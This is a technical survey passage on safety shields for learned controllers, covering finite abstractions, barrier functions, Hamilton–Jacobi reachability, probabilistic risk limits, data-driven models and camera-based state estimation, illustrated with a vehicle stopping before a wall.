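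Separate controllers can still fail where a joint one would succeed. For example, a room with a weak heater may stay warm enough only if the neighbouring room stays in the upper half of its temperature range. A joint controller can ensure this, but the room's own controller must be designed without assuming it. The method also requires the safe set to consist of a separate range for each group of variables. A minimum gap between two cars can be expressed this way only if the gap itself is a state variable.

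### Changing the coordinates

Boxes are convenient but can fit a plant's motion badly. Suppose each step turns the state by 45 degrees around the origin. A square cell becomes a tilted square, and the smallest upright box around it has twice the area, so the model gains spurious transitions at every step. In polar coordinates, the same step only shifts the angle, so the image of a cell is the same size as the cell.

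Changing coordinates moves the difficulty to the specification. In polar coordinates, a straight wall becomes a curve, which the designer has to round outwards to whole cells. Cells near the origin also become very narrow. For a nonlinear plant, finding good coordinates can itself be a research problem.

A change of coordinates can also make a plant monotone, and reversing a sign is often enough. The vehicle's next distance falls as its speed rises, so the plant is monotone in speed and *minus* the distance, rather than in speed and distance. Larger values of both coordinates then mean more danger. According to Saoud and colleagues, other plants become monotone in less obvious coordinates, and many of the rest consist of interconnected monotone parts.

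### Binary decision diagrams

A binary decision diagram stores a set of cells as a graph of yes-or-no questions about the binary digits of the cell numbers. Cells with the same remaining questions share part of the graph. If 16 cells are numbered from 0 to 15, the set of cells 8 to 15 can be stored with a single question, whether the first of the four digits is 1. The diagram stores the table without losing precision.

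The size of a binary decision diagram depends heavily on the order in which it tests the binary digits. To check whether two $n$-digit binary numbers are equal, a diagram that alternates between their digits needs a number of nodes proportional to $n$. A diagram that tests the whole first number before the second needs at least $2^n$ nodes, because it must distinguish every possible value of the first number. The order matters for a transition table because the table relates each cell's binary number to those of its successors.

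Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2023) write in *Neural Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis and Deployment* that these diagrams are compact for plants with few state variables but still need too much memory in higher dimensions. They also slow the computation down, so version 2 of SCOTS, the synthesis tool that van der Velden used for comparison, moved away from them. Keeping only one action per cell, and choosing the same action for neighbouring cells where possible, shrinks the diagram of a finished controller, but the controller is then no longer maximally permissive.

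### Searching near a network's proposals

NNSynth, the method from Sun's dissertation, saves a lot of computing time by including only a trained network's proposed actions and nearby ones in the finite model. Sun and Shoukry (2021) designed it for plants with random disturbances and tasks with a limited number of steps. For each cell and time step, dynamic programming picks the action with the highest probability of success. Before each new round of training, a network learns to imitate the controller from the previous round.

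Sun and Shoukry compared this with AMYTISS, a conventional tool for the same kind of problem:

| Plant | Cell-action pairs | NNSynth | AMYTISS | Success probability, NNSynth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, 2 variables | 705,600 | 49 s | 108 s | 96% |
| Heating in 5 rooms | 3.4 million | 319 s | 34,640 s | 95% |
| Road traffic, 5 variables | 125 million | 368 s | 23,100 s | 80% |

The smaller search explains only part of these differences. For the heating system, NNSynth examined a ninth of the actions (49 of 441) but ran 108 times as fast as AMYTISS. Both tools ran on a single processor core, and AMYTISS is designed for parallel computing, so the gap may be smaller on a machine with more cores.

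The robot's success probability rose as the search extended further around the network's proposal, from 55 percent with 4 actions per cell to 81 percent with 16 and 96 percent with 100. Repeated rounds also helped. Five rounds of 50 training passes each gave 90 percent, whereas a single round of 250 passes gave 54 percent.

All these probabilities describe the finite model. Sun and Shoukry bound the difference between its success probability $\hat p$ and the plant's success probability $p$ by

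$$|\hat p - p| \le \lambda H A L,$$

where $\lambda$ is the cell width, $H$ the number of steps and $A$ the volume of the state space. The constant $L$ limits how quickly the probability density of the next state changes with the current state. For the robot, $\lambda = 0.5$, $H = 16$ and $A = 400$, and the noise makes $L$ about 0.15. The bound is then about 475. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so on this grid the theorem gives no guarantee at all.

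The same kind of search would be sound in a safety game without probabilities. Leaving out actions reduces the controller's choices but not the environment's, so every cell that is winning without those actions is also winning with them. The designer would only lose some allowable actions.

### Compressing the tables with neural networks

Majumdar and colleagues use networks to store the tables. They build the full transition table on a hard disk and train a network to reproduce it. The network is much smaller than the table, so it can replace the table in working memory. The program can find every mistake the network makes by comparing its output with every row of the table.

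One version of the method predicts the centre and half-width of each reachable box. The program finds the largest error in each quantity over the whole table, adds the two errors and widens every predicted box by the sum. Each widened box then contains the true reachable box, so no transition is missing. But a large error in one row makes the boxes in all the other rows less precise.

Suppose the vehicle is in cell 5 at speed 2 and holds its speed. Its true next distance is between 2.5 and 4 metres, and the action is allowable. The network predicts a centre of 3.15 metres, which is off by 0.1, and a half-width of 0.7, which is off by 0.05. If the largest errors anywhere in the table are 0.3 and 0.2, adding them to the predicted half-width gives 1.2 metres, so the box extends from 1.95 to 4.35 metres. It then touches cell 1, which is losing at speed 2, so the action is no longer allowable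 in the model because of errors in other rows.

The other version predicts which cells lie at two opposite corners of the box, and the program keeps a list of the rows that the network gets wrong. Errors in those rows then have no effect on the rest. For a car with five state variables and 30.7 million cell-action pairs, the results were:

| Representation | Memory | Spurious transitions added | Compression | Computing the controller |
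|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full table | 364 GB | none | none | out of memory |
| Centre and half-width | 0.5 MB | 53% | 50 hours | 5.2 hours |
| Corners with a list of exceptions | 33 MB | 0.003% | 57 hours | 3.6 hours |

The memory figures cover only the networks, not the list of exceptions. For this car the list is short, with about 1,000 rows for the forward transitions. For TORA, the cart from the verification benchmarks, the network got 13 percent of the rows wrong, and the list takes up a substantial part of the memory the method is supposed to save. On a small plant, the method saves little memory even without counting the list. For an inverted pendulum, the corner method's networks take 20.8 megabytes, compared with 22.7 for the original table.

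The method reduces the memory needed to compute a controller, but it still requires building the full table first. It is also sound only with respect to that table. In these experiments, Majumdar and colleagues built the tables from sampled trajectories, so the guarantee about the plant is statistical rather than strict.

They compress finished controllers in a similar way. A network scores every action in each cell, and training counts the network as correct if any allowable action scores highest. The network can therefore choose actions that vary smoothly from cell to cell, which are easier to learn. A small table overrides the network where it still picks a forbidden action, which happened in at most 3.6 percent of the winning cells. Compressing the controller for the five-variable car from 47 gigabytes to a 1.5-megabyte network took a little more than three hours of computing.

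The compressed controller gives only one action for most cells, so a shield cannot use it to decide whether another action is allowable. The shield could still use it to choose a replacement action when it intervenes. To compress the full table, a designer could train a network to classify every pair of a cell and an action. The designer would then need to store exceptions only for the forbidden pairs that the network accepts, because rejecting an allowable action is safe as long as every winning cell keeps at least one action.

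### When a finite model can prove that no controller exists

If the deletion algorithm finds no safe controller, the plant may still have one. A finite model is complete if a controller exists for the model exactly when one exists for the plant. According to Saoud and colleagues, researchers could previously construct complete models only for incrementally stable plants, meaning roughly those whose trajectories converge under the same actions. Earlier work had also achieved a form of completeness for plants with extra disturbances, but those disturbances can make a controllable plant uncontrollable.

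In August 2026, Saoud and colleagues published a method for monotone plants that uses two finite models. The upper model replaces every state in a cell with the most dangerous state in that cell, and the lower model uses the least dangerous one. Both assume the worst disturbance. A controller for the upper model also works on the plant, and if no controller exists for the lower model, none exists for the plant. If only the lower model has a controller, the method doesn't determine whether the plant has one.

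In the wall example with one-metre cells, the upper model starts each step from the near edge of a cell and the lower model from just inside the far edge. They allow each new speed from the following distances, in metres:

| New speed | Lower model | Exact | Upper model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 7.5 | 9 |

At 2.5 metres, a new speed of 2 is unsafe even in the lower model, so any safe controller must rule it out and the shield's intervention is necessary. At 4.5 metres, the two models give different limits, and the intervention may be unnecessary. All five cells in which $z = d - 2v$ failed its check lie in the range where the limits differ. With half-metre cells, the two models give the same limits, so the table of actions is exact.

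Each model needs only one transition per cell and action, as long as the disturbance set is a single box. In the wall example, that makes 120 transitions instead of 201.

Saoud and colleagues also show how small the cells must be for a desired precision. Let $\eta_j$ be the largest cell width in direction $j$, and let $\alpha_{ij}$ bound the derivative of the $i$th component of the next state with respect to the $j$th component of the current one. Suppose

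$$\varepsilon_i \ge \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\eta_j \qquad \text{for every } i.$$

If the upper model then has no controller, the plant also has none when an additional disturbance of up to $\varepsilon$ acts on it and the safety requirement is tightened by $\eta$. So the method can miss only controllers that are barely safe. In the car-following example, a precision of 0.5 in both variables requires cells of width 0.25, which makes $280 \times 60 = 16{,}800$ cells, compared with 280 on a coarse $20 \times 14$ grid. The upper model's safe region almost coincides with the exact one on the fine grid but is clearly smaller on the coarse grid.

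The method is still subject to the exponential growth, and the examples have only two or three state variables. It also requires a safety specification that respects the order, meaning that if a state is safe, every less dangerous state is safe too. Keeping a distance from a wall meets this requirement, but driving around a pole on either side doesn't, because the unsafe positions lie between safe ones.

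### Barrier functions and Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Allowable actions can also come from a function of the continuous state, without cells. The barrier certificate in the previous section was for one fixed controller. A control barrier function applies to the plant itself. It is a function $B$ that is positive on all unsafe states, and for every state with $B(x) \le 0$ there must be an action $u$ such that

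$$B(f(x,u,w)) \le \lambda B(x) \qquad \text{for every } w \in W,$$

with a fixed $\lambda$ that is at least 0 and less than 1. The allowable actions at $x$ are those that satisfy this inequality. For the vehicle, one such function is

$$B(d,v) = \max\left\{0,\ \tfrac{1}{2}(v^2-1)\right\} - d.$$

It is zero or negative exactly where the vehicle can still stop in time. With $\lambda = 0$, the inequality gives the exact limits. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the vehicle may use at most half of its margin in one step. At 8 metres and speed 2, its margin is 6.5 metres. Accelerating would leave 0.5 metres in the worst case, which is allowed with $\lambda = 0$ but not with $\lambda = 0.5$. A larger $\lambda$ makes the vehicle slow down earlier and more gently, but it also rules out some safe actions.

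A barrier function needs no grid, and a shield based on one can be very fast. For many plants in continuous time, the barrier condition is linear in the action, so a small quadratic program can find the nearest allowable action. It is harder to find $B$ and prove that a suitable action exists everywhere within the actuators' limits. For plants with polynomial dynamics, an optimisation program can search for a polynomial $B$. Otherwise, a designer may have to rely on physical insight or train a network to serve as $B$ and verify it. A valid $B$ gives a strict guarantee, but it may cover only a small part of the states that could be kept safe, and a failed search does not prove that no valid $B$ exists.

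Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the largest safe set directly. It starts with a function $\ell$ that is negative exactly on the unsafe states, such as the distance to the wall. In discrete time, it then repeats

$$V_0 = \ell, \qquad V_{k+1}(x) = \min\left\{\ell(x),\ \max_{u}\, \min_{w}\, V_k(f(x,u,w))\right\}.$$

This is the deletion procedure with numbers in place of yes-or-no answers. The limit $V(x)$ is the smallest value of $\ell$ that the plant ever reaches under the best possible control and the worst possible disturbance. At 5 metres and speed 3, for example, the vehicle can stop with at least 1 metre to spare, so $V = 1$, whereas the finite model only classifies the cell as winning. In continuous time, $V$ satisfies a partial differential equation, the Hamilton–Jacobi equation, which gives the method its name.

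The method needs a model of the plant and its disturbances, but it doesn't require anyone to guess a function. Programs usually solve the equation on a grid of points and interpolate between them, so computing time and memory grow exponentially with dimension, as they do for a finite model. The result is often more accurate than a finite model on a similar grid, because interpolation can place the boundary of the safe set between grid points. But the numerical error can go in either direction, so an unsafe state near the boundary may appear safe, whereas a symbolic abstraction may reject safe states but never accepts unsafe ones. Researchers also train neural networks to approximate $V$ in higher dimensions, which avoids the grid but makes the error harder to bound. Using $-V$ as a candidate for $B$ and verifying the barrier condition separately can recover a guarantee. In the wall example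 this works without any correction, because $-V$ equals the function $B$ above.

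## When the model or the measured state is uncertain

Every guarantee so far assumes that disturbances stay within their bound, that the plant follows its equations, and that the measurement places the plant in the correct cell. Suppose the floor in the wall example is wetter than the designer expected, so the vehicle can slip by up to 1 metre per step instead of 0.5. The table computed on half-metre cells has the exact limits for the smaller slip, so it allows the vehicle to hold speed 2 at a distance of 4 metres. If the vehicle slips a full metre during that step, it ends up 1 metre from the wall at speed 2. The table lists no action for this state, because braking still carries the vehicle forward another metre, and it hits the wall if it slips at all.

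The coarser table for one-metre cells would have prevented this crash, but only by coincidence. It allows speed 2 only from 5 metres, which is the exact limit for slips of up to 1 metre, because rounding outwards had already added every transition that the larger slip can cause. If the slip can reach 1.1 metres, the coarse table fails too.

A shield can detect a wrong bound by comparing each new state with the successors in its model. After holding speed 2 from 4 metres, the vehicle should be at least 1.5 metres from the wall, so a measured distance of 1 metre reveals the error, though in this case too late to help.

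Worn brakes have the same effect as a larger disturbance, because the vehicle ends up in states that the model excludes. A misread state makes the shield use the wrong row of a correct table. For example, at 3.2 metres and speed 2, the vehicle has to brake, but if the sensor reports 5.2 metres, the shield allows it to hold its speed as well as brake.

### Probabilities instead of a worst case

Assuming a larger slip would make the vehicle brake earlier everywhere, even if large slips are rare. Some disturbances, such as Gaussian noise, have no bound. The designer can instead give each transition a probability and accept a small risk of an accident. The finite model then becomes a Markov decision process (MDP), in which each action in a cell leads to a probability distribution over the next cells.

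Let $r(q)$ be the lowest probability of an accident that any controller can achieve from cell $q$, and let $r(q,u)$ be the risk if the controller takes action $u$ now and the safest actions afterwards. Unsafe cells have $r(q) = 1$. For all other cells,

$$r(q,u) = \sum_{q'} P(q' \mid q,u)\, r(q'), \qquad r(q) = \min_u r(q,u).$$

A program starts with $r = 0$ in all safe cells and applies these equations repeatedly. After $k$ rounds, it has computed the risk of an accident within $k$ steps. An action is allowable if $r(q,u) \le \lambda$, where the designer chooses the threshold $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0$ and no limit on the number of steps, this gives the same table as the deletion algorithm.

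One probability per transition is usually not accurate for a whole cell. Suppose the slip is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.5 metres and the vehicle holds speed 2. From 3.2 metres, it ends up less than 1 metre from the wall with a probability of 60 percent. From 3.3 metres, the probability is 40 percent. A cell that covers this range therefore needs an interval of probabilities, from 0.4 to 0.6. For the one-metre cell from 3 to 4 metres, the interval runs from 0 to 1 and provides no information. To get a sound upper bound on the risk, the program uses the least favourable probabilities that the intervals allow, giving as much probability as possible to the riskiest successors. (NNSynth instead works with single probabilities and bounds the resulting error separately.)

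If the disturbance has only a few possible outcomes, the program can assign each outcome's whole probability to the riskiest cell it may lead to. Suppose the slip is at most 0.5 metres in 98 percent of steps and between 0.5 and 1 metre in the other 2 percent, independently of earlier steps. On the half-metre grid, the vehicle holds speed 2 somewhere between 4 and 4.5 metres:

- After a normal slip, it may be in the cell from 1.5 to 2 metres, where braking fails only if another large slip follows. The risk there is 2 percent.
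- After a large slip, it may be in the cell from 1 to 1.5 metres, where the model counts a crash as certain.

The risk of holding is therefore at most $0.98 \times 0.02 + 0.02 \times 1$, or about 4 percent. The vehicle may hold if the risk threshold is 5 percent, but must brake if it is 1 percent. The calculation would underestimate the risk on a patch of ice, where one large slip makes the next more likely.

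### An early case: aircraft collision avoidance

*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) applies this kind of calculation to networks that advise a pilot when another aircraft approaches. The networks choose among nine advisories, such as "do not climb" or "descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more". Each possible previous advisory has its own network, whose inputs are the relative altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, and the time until they are less than 500 feet apart horizontally. A near mid-air collision occurs if they are also less than 100 feet apart vertically at that time.

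In each one-second step, the other aircraft accelerates up, down or not at all with equal probability. The pilot responds to an advisory one second late and accelerates in the wrong direction 20 percent of the time.

Since the networks are already trained, the recursion uses the riskiest advisory that the network might give in a cell, where a shield would use the safest available action:

$$r(q) = \max_{u \in \bar N(q)} \sum_i p_i \max_{q' \in \hat F_i(q,u)} r(q').$$

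The set $\bar N(q)$ contains every advisory that a network verifier cannot rule out in cell $q$. Outcome $i$ has probability $p_i$ and can lead to the cells in $\hat F_i(q,u)$.

Katz and colleagues first tested this with the other aircraft initially descending at 90 feet per second. Splitting only the cells in which the network could give more than one advisory produced 340,000 cells and a risk bound of 100 percent. They then also split cells whose possible successors had very different risks, which lowered the bound to 3.05 percent with 8.9 million cells. A further splitting rule lowered it to 2.68 percent with 12 million cells. A uniform grid of the smallest cells would have needed 236 million.

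The full problem took about ten days on nine processor cores. For every encounter that begins 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, the probability of a near collision is below 6.05 percent. This bound is guaranteed for the whole encounter, but only under the assumed accelerations and pilot errors. If both aircraft start in level flight, the bound is 4.73 percent and stays close to simulation results.

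The formula-based check by Teuber and colleagues, which most of their collision-avoidance networks failed, does not use probabilities. A network fails if any permitted motion of the aircraft, however unlikely, leads to a collision, so a network that fails can still have a low risk as Katz and colleagues define it.

Katz and colleagues expected their method to scale badly to networks that take images as input. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, studied such a case, in which an aircraft uses a camera to follow the centre line of a taxiway. They avoided modelling the images by using statistics on how often the perception network confuses one position with another.

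### Risk per step and risk over a whole run

A shield with threshold $\lambda$ limits the risk of each action, but small risks add up over a run. Scarbro and colleagues prove that if every action satisfies $r(q,u) \le \lambda$, the probability of an accident within $n$ steps is at most

$$1 - (1-\lambda)^n.$$

Each action leads directly to an unsafe state with a probability of at most $\lambda$, so with $\lambda = 0.01$, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within 100 steps is at most 63 percent. Computing $r$ with a longer lookahead doesn't improve this bound in general. The theorem assumes that the controller knows the true state and always has an action below the threshold.

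Other shields compare each action with the safest one available and allow it if its risk is not much higher. They always allow at least one action, but they don't bound the total risk over a run, because even the safest action may be dangerous.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) studies how to limit the risk of a whole run directly. In one example, an agent makes two choices and then faces an unavoidable 10 percent risk of an accident. Each choice is between a harmless action and one with an extra 10 percent risk of an immediate accident. If the limit for the run is 20 percent, the agent can take one risky action, because the total risk is then 19 percent, but taking both would raise it to 27.1 percent. Whether the agent may take the second risky action therefore depends on whether it took the first, so a table indexed only by the current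 state is not enough.

A shield can handle this example by keeping a running tally of the additional risk the agent has taken:

$$\sum_k P_k \bigl( r(q_k,u_k) - r(q_k) \bigr),$$

where $P_k$ is the probability of reaching step $k$ along the path the agent actually took. The budget is the limit minus the unavoidable risk, or 0.1 here. The first risky action uses 0.09 of it. The second would add 0.081, so the shield blocks it.

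But the tally doesn't include what the agent would have done on other paths. Suppose an agent enters one of two rooms with equal probability. In each room it can act safely or cause a certain accident, and the limit is a 50 percent chance of an accident. An agent that is reckless in only one room meets the limit, whichever room it is. A shield that never interferes with agents that meet the limit must therefore allow the reckless action in each room. But then it also allows an agent that is reckless in both, which always has an accident. Heck and colleagues use this example to prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, some tasks have no shield that both guarantees the limit and never interferes with an agent that meets it. The ordinary shield does both when the limit is zero.

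The tally shield never interferes with a safe agent, but it can let an agent exceed the limit. Heck and colleagues also define a pessimistic shield, which assumes that the agent would take the riskiest actions on every other path. This shield always keeps the agent within the limit, but it was overly conservative in their experiments.

Their third option is a shield that guarantees the limit but could not allow any more behaviour without breaking it. In the two-room example, one such shield allows recklessness only in the first room and another only in the second. To approach such a shield, a program starts with the safest actions and goes through recorded runs. It adds each recorded choice, together with the history that led to it, only if the worst agent allowed by the enlarged shield still meets the limit. The program can also do this while the agent operates, provided it updates the shield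 only between runs. Updating during a run could permit recklessness in whichever room the agent entered, and the total risk would again be 100 percent.

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on small simulated tasks with known probabilities. The following results are for agents trained without regard to safety. Each entry gives the probability of an accident, followed by the share of actions the shield allowed:

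| Task | Limit | Ordinary shield | Limit on added risk per step | Built from recorded runs | Updated between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 10% | 0% / 2.0% | 0% / 2.0% | 10.0% / 20.2% | 10.0% / 20.4% |
| Power management | 5% | 0% / 77.1% | 47.9% / 100% | 5.0% / 84.8% | 4.7% / 83.9% |
| Drone delivery | 20% | 0% / 20.7% | 24.0% / 100% | 20.0% / 65.6% | 16.0% / 53.8% |

The per-step shield either behaved like the ordinary one or stopped intervening and exceeded the risk limit. It did better in some other tests, such as one with a drone that chose its actions at random under a 20 percent risk limit. There it allowed 83.9 percent of actions at a risk of 5.2 percent, while both new shields allowed 72.2 percent. The new shields usually came close to their final permissiveness after about 40,000 construction steps. Even the slowest answered about 700 queries per second.

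These tasks are finite from the start. On a continuous plant, the guarantee would hold only if the finite model's probabilities bound the plant's. Zhong (2023), in *Formal Methods for Sandboxing Controllers in Cyber-Physical Systems*, had already built a supervisor of this kind for continuous plants with random disturbances. It uses the history of the run to estimate the risk of accepting an untrusted controller's action. If the risk is too high, it instead applies the action of a fallback controller computed from a finite abstraction.

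### Building the finite model from data

If nobody knows the plant's equations exactly, the transitions have to come from measurements. As with simulated transitions, the model is sound only if the designer can bound how quickly the plant's behaviour changes between measurements.

Suppose the vehicle's slip is an unknown function of its position alone, and changes by at most 0.3 metres per metre of floor (a Lipschitz bound). If the slip measured at 3 metres is 0.2 metres, then it is at most 0.5 metres anywhere between 3 and 4 metres. A second measurement of 0.2 metres at 4 metres lowers this limit to 0.35 metres, which the slip could reach only in the middle of the cell. A model built from these limits is sound if the Lipschitz bound is correct and the measurements are exact. If the measurements have bounded errors, the limits must be widened by the error bound.

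Hashimoto, Saoud and colleagues, in *Learning-based Symbolic Abstractions for Nonlinear Control Systems*, use a more flexible version of this idea. Their plant is

$$x' = f(x,u) + d(x) + v,$$

where $f$ is known, $d$ is unknown and the noise $v$ is bounded. After each step, they subtract $f(x,u)$ from the measured next state, which leaves a noisy sample of $d$. Gaussian process regression fits a curve to these samples and computes an uncertainty $\sigma(x)$ that is larger far from the data. If $\mu(x)$ is the fitted curve, each component of $d$ satisfies

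$$|d(x) - \mu(x)| \le \beta\, \sigma(x).$$

The factor $\beta$ depends on the data and on a constant $B$, which limits how large and how irregular $d$ can be by bounding its norm in a space of functions defined by the regression's kernel. If $B$ is large enough, the inequality holds with certainty. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that it is generally hard to find a value of $B$ that is large enough but not too conservative.

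The method adds the noise bound and a margin for the distance between grid points, and lists every grid point in the resulting box as a successor. It also keeps all earlier bounds on $d$ and uses their intersection, so new data can remove transitions but never add any. The safe region can therefore only grow. Starting with a controller known to be safe, the algorithm collects data, recomputes the table and repeats. It chooses the allowable action whose predicted next state is most uncertain, so the plant explores without leaving the safe region. The algorithm stops when a round of new data no longer enlarges that region.

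Other bounds for Gaussian processes hold only with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the data set used to build the model. With $\delta = 0.01$, up to 1 percent of data sets may produce a wrong model, and a shield built from such a model could fail in run after run. If a correct model limits the risk of an accident in a run to 5 percent, the overall risk, including the chance of a wrong model, is at most 6 percent. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that the probabilistic bound they compare with theirs grows without limit as $\delta$ approaches zero, so it cannot provide certainty.

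A designer can also get statistical confidence without any regularity assumption, but the resulting claim is weaker. Suppose the designer lists the successors for one cell and action, then tests the list with 299 new random simulations and finds no missing transition. The designer can then be 95 percent confident that a further random simulation has at most a 1 percent chance of revealing one. Making the same claim for all 120 cell-action pairs in the wall example at once takes about 775 simulations per pair. The claim applies only to states and slips drawn in the same way as in the test, so a network that repeatedly steers the vehicle into one corner of a cell may encounter a missing transition far more often.

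A neural network can also serve as the learned model. In *Binary Combinatorial Optimization-based Path Planning and Optimal Transition Control*, Farid and Jungers fit a ReLU network to data from an unknown plant and use the regions where the network is affine as cells. Their guarantee requires a bound on the network's error over the whole operating region, and low test error does not provide one.

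### Keeping a shield valid when the plant changes

A correct model can become outdated when a car carries a heavier load or its brakes wear. A designer can include such changes in the disturbance bound from the start, but this makes the shield too cautious while the plant is in good condition. In *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026) instead update the shield whenever an engineer changes the plant's model.

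Stolz and colleagues treat the shield as one of several linked models of the same machine. The shield's parameters are the available actions, the plant's equations and the set of safe states. The models are consistent if these parameters agree with what all the other models imply. If an engineer enters a new vehicle mass, a rule recalculates the shield's parameters automatically. The learned controller has no parameters that an engineer can adjust in this way, so they judge it by its performance, for example how often it reaches the goal. If performance falls too low, they train the controller further or from scratch with the new shield.

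They tested this on a simulated vehicle that has to reach a goal among ten circular obstacles. The shield uses barrier functions instead of a finite abstraction, and requires the distance to each obstacle to be at least the braking distance

$$\frac{m v^2}{2F},$$

where $m$ is the mass, $F$ the maximum braking force and $v$ the speed towards the obstacle. The original values were $m = 1$ and $F = 2$. At speed 2, the vehicle needs a distance of 1 to stop. If the braking force falls to 1, it needs 2, but an outdated shield still assumes 1.

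Stolz and colleagues varied the mass from 0.4 to 1.6 and the braking and accelerating forces from 0.5 to 3.5. They ran five trained controllers for 100 episodes each at every setting. With the outdated shield, collisions occurred mainly when the braking force was low or the mass was high. Updating the shield eliminated collisions at every setting, although the updated shield intervened more often when the braking force was low. Retraining the controllers improved performance when the accelerating force was high and otherwise made little difference.

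The same procedure would work for a table of allowable actions, but the program would have to recompute the affected transitions and rerun the deletion algorithm. In either case, someone has to notice the change first. The consistency check compares models with each other, so it can't detect worn brakes until a measurement or inspection updates the plant's model. In the experiment, the shield received the simulator's exact new values.

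An update can also come too late for the plant's current state. A vehicle 4.5 metres from the wall at speed 3 can still stop with slips of up to 0.5 metres, but with slips of up to 1 metre it needs 5 metres, so the new table has no action for it. Changing the table is safer while the vehicle is standing still or in any other state that is winning under both models.

### Seeing the state through a camera

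If a sensor's error has a known bound, the shield can look up every cell compatible with the reading and allow only the actions permitted in all of them, as it does with delayed actions. When a neural network estimates the position from camera images, its error has no such bound. Conformal prediction gives a statistical bound instead, and Scarbro and colleagues use it to turn the network's single estimate into a set of possible states.

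The method needs calibration images with known true states that the network did not see in training. In a common version, the score of an image is 1 minus the probability that the network assigns to the true state, so a worse prediction gets a higher score. With 99 calibration images and a target of 95 percent, the program uses the 95th-lowest score as its cutoff. For each new image, it keeps every state whose score would not exceed the cutoff. This set contains the true state with at least 95 percent probability, as long as the new image comes from the same distribution as the calibration images.

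Suppose the cutoff is 0.9, so the program keeps every state with a probability of at least 10 percent. The vehicle is moving at speed 2, and the network assigns 50 percent to cell 5, 30 percent to cell 4, 15 percent to cell 3 and 5 percent to cell 6. A shield that used only the most likely cell would let the vehicle hold its speed. The conformal shield looks up cells 3, 4 and 5. Since cells 3 and 4 allow only "brake", it makes the vehicle brake.

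Scarbro and colleagues tested this in simulation, with a small wheeled robot in place of the aircraft. They collected 5,500 camera images and used 15 percent of them for calibration. The robot's heading and its position relative to the centre line give 15 possible states, and the robot can go straight, left or right. The shield looked five steps ahead, with risk thresholds of 10, 20 and 30 percent, and the prediction sets had targets of 95, 99 and 99.5 percent. A model checker computed the probability that the robot would leave the taxiway or turn too far within 30 steps.

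The conformal shield generally made failure less likely than a shield that used the network's single estimate. But larger prediction sets more often left the robot with no action that was allowable in every state in the set. The analysis counted such a run as stuck and ended it, which prevented any later failure. With a target of 95 percent, the robot completed its run more often than with the single-estimate shield, but with higher targets it got stuck so frequently that it completed its run less often.

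Scarbro and colleagues' theorem about whole runs assumes perfect perception, so it does not cover this shield. For imperfect perception, they aim for a local guarantee that, with a probability of at least, say, 95 percent, the chosen action leaves a way to keep the later risk below the threshold if perception is perfect from then on. They do not prove this guarantee. The shield changes which states the robot visits, so the images it sees during operation may differ from the calibration images. They suggest collecting new calibration data with the shield active and repeating the process, but leave this to future work.

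Even if the local guarantee held at every step, it would provide little assurance over a long run. If each prediction set independently missed the true state 5 percent of the time, at least one set would miss it in 79 percent of 30-step runs. Most misses might be harmless, because the chosen action may also be allowable in the true state. But camera errors are rarely independent. Low sun, for example, can hide the centre line for many steps in a row. The sets may also miss the true state much more often in those conditions, because the 95 percent coverage is an average over all images.
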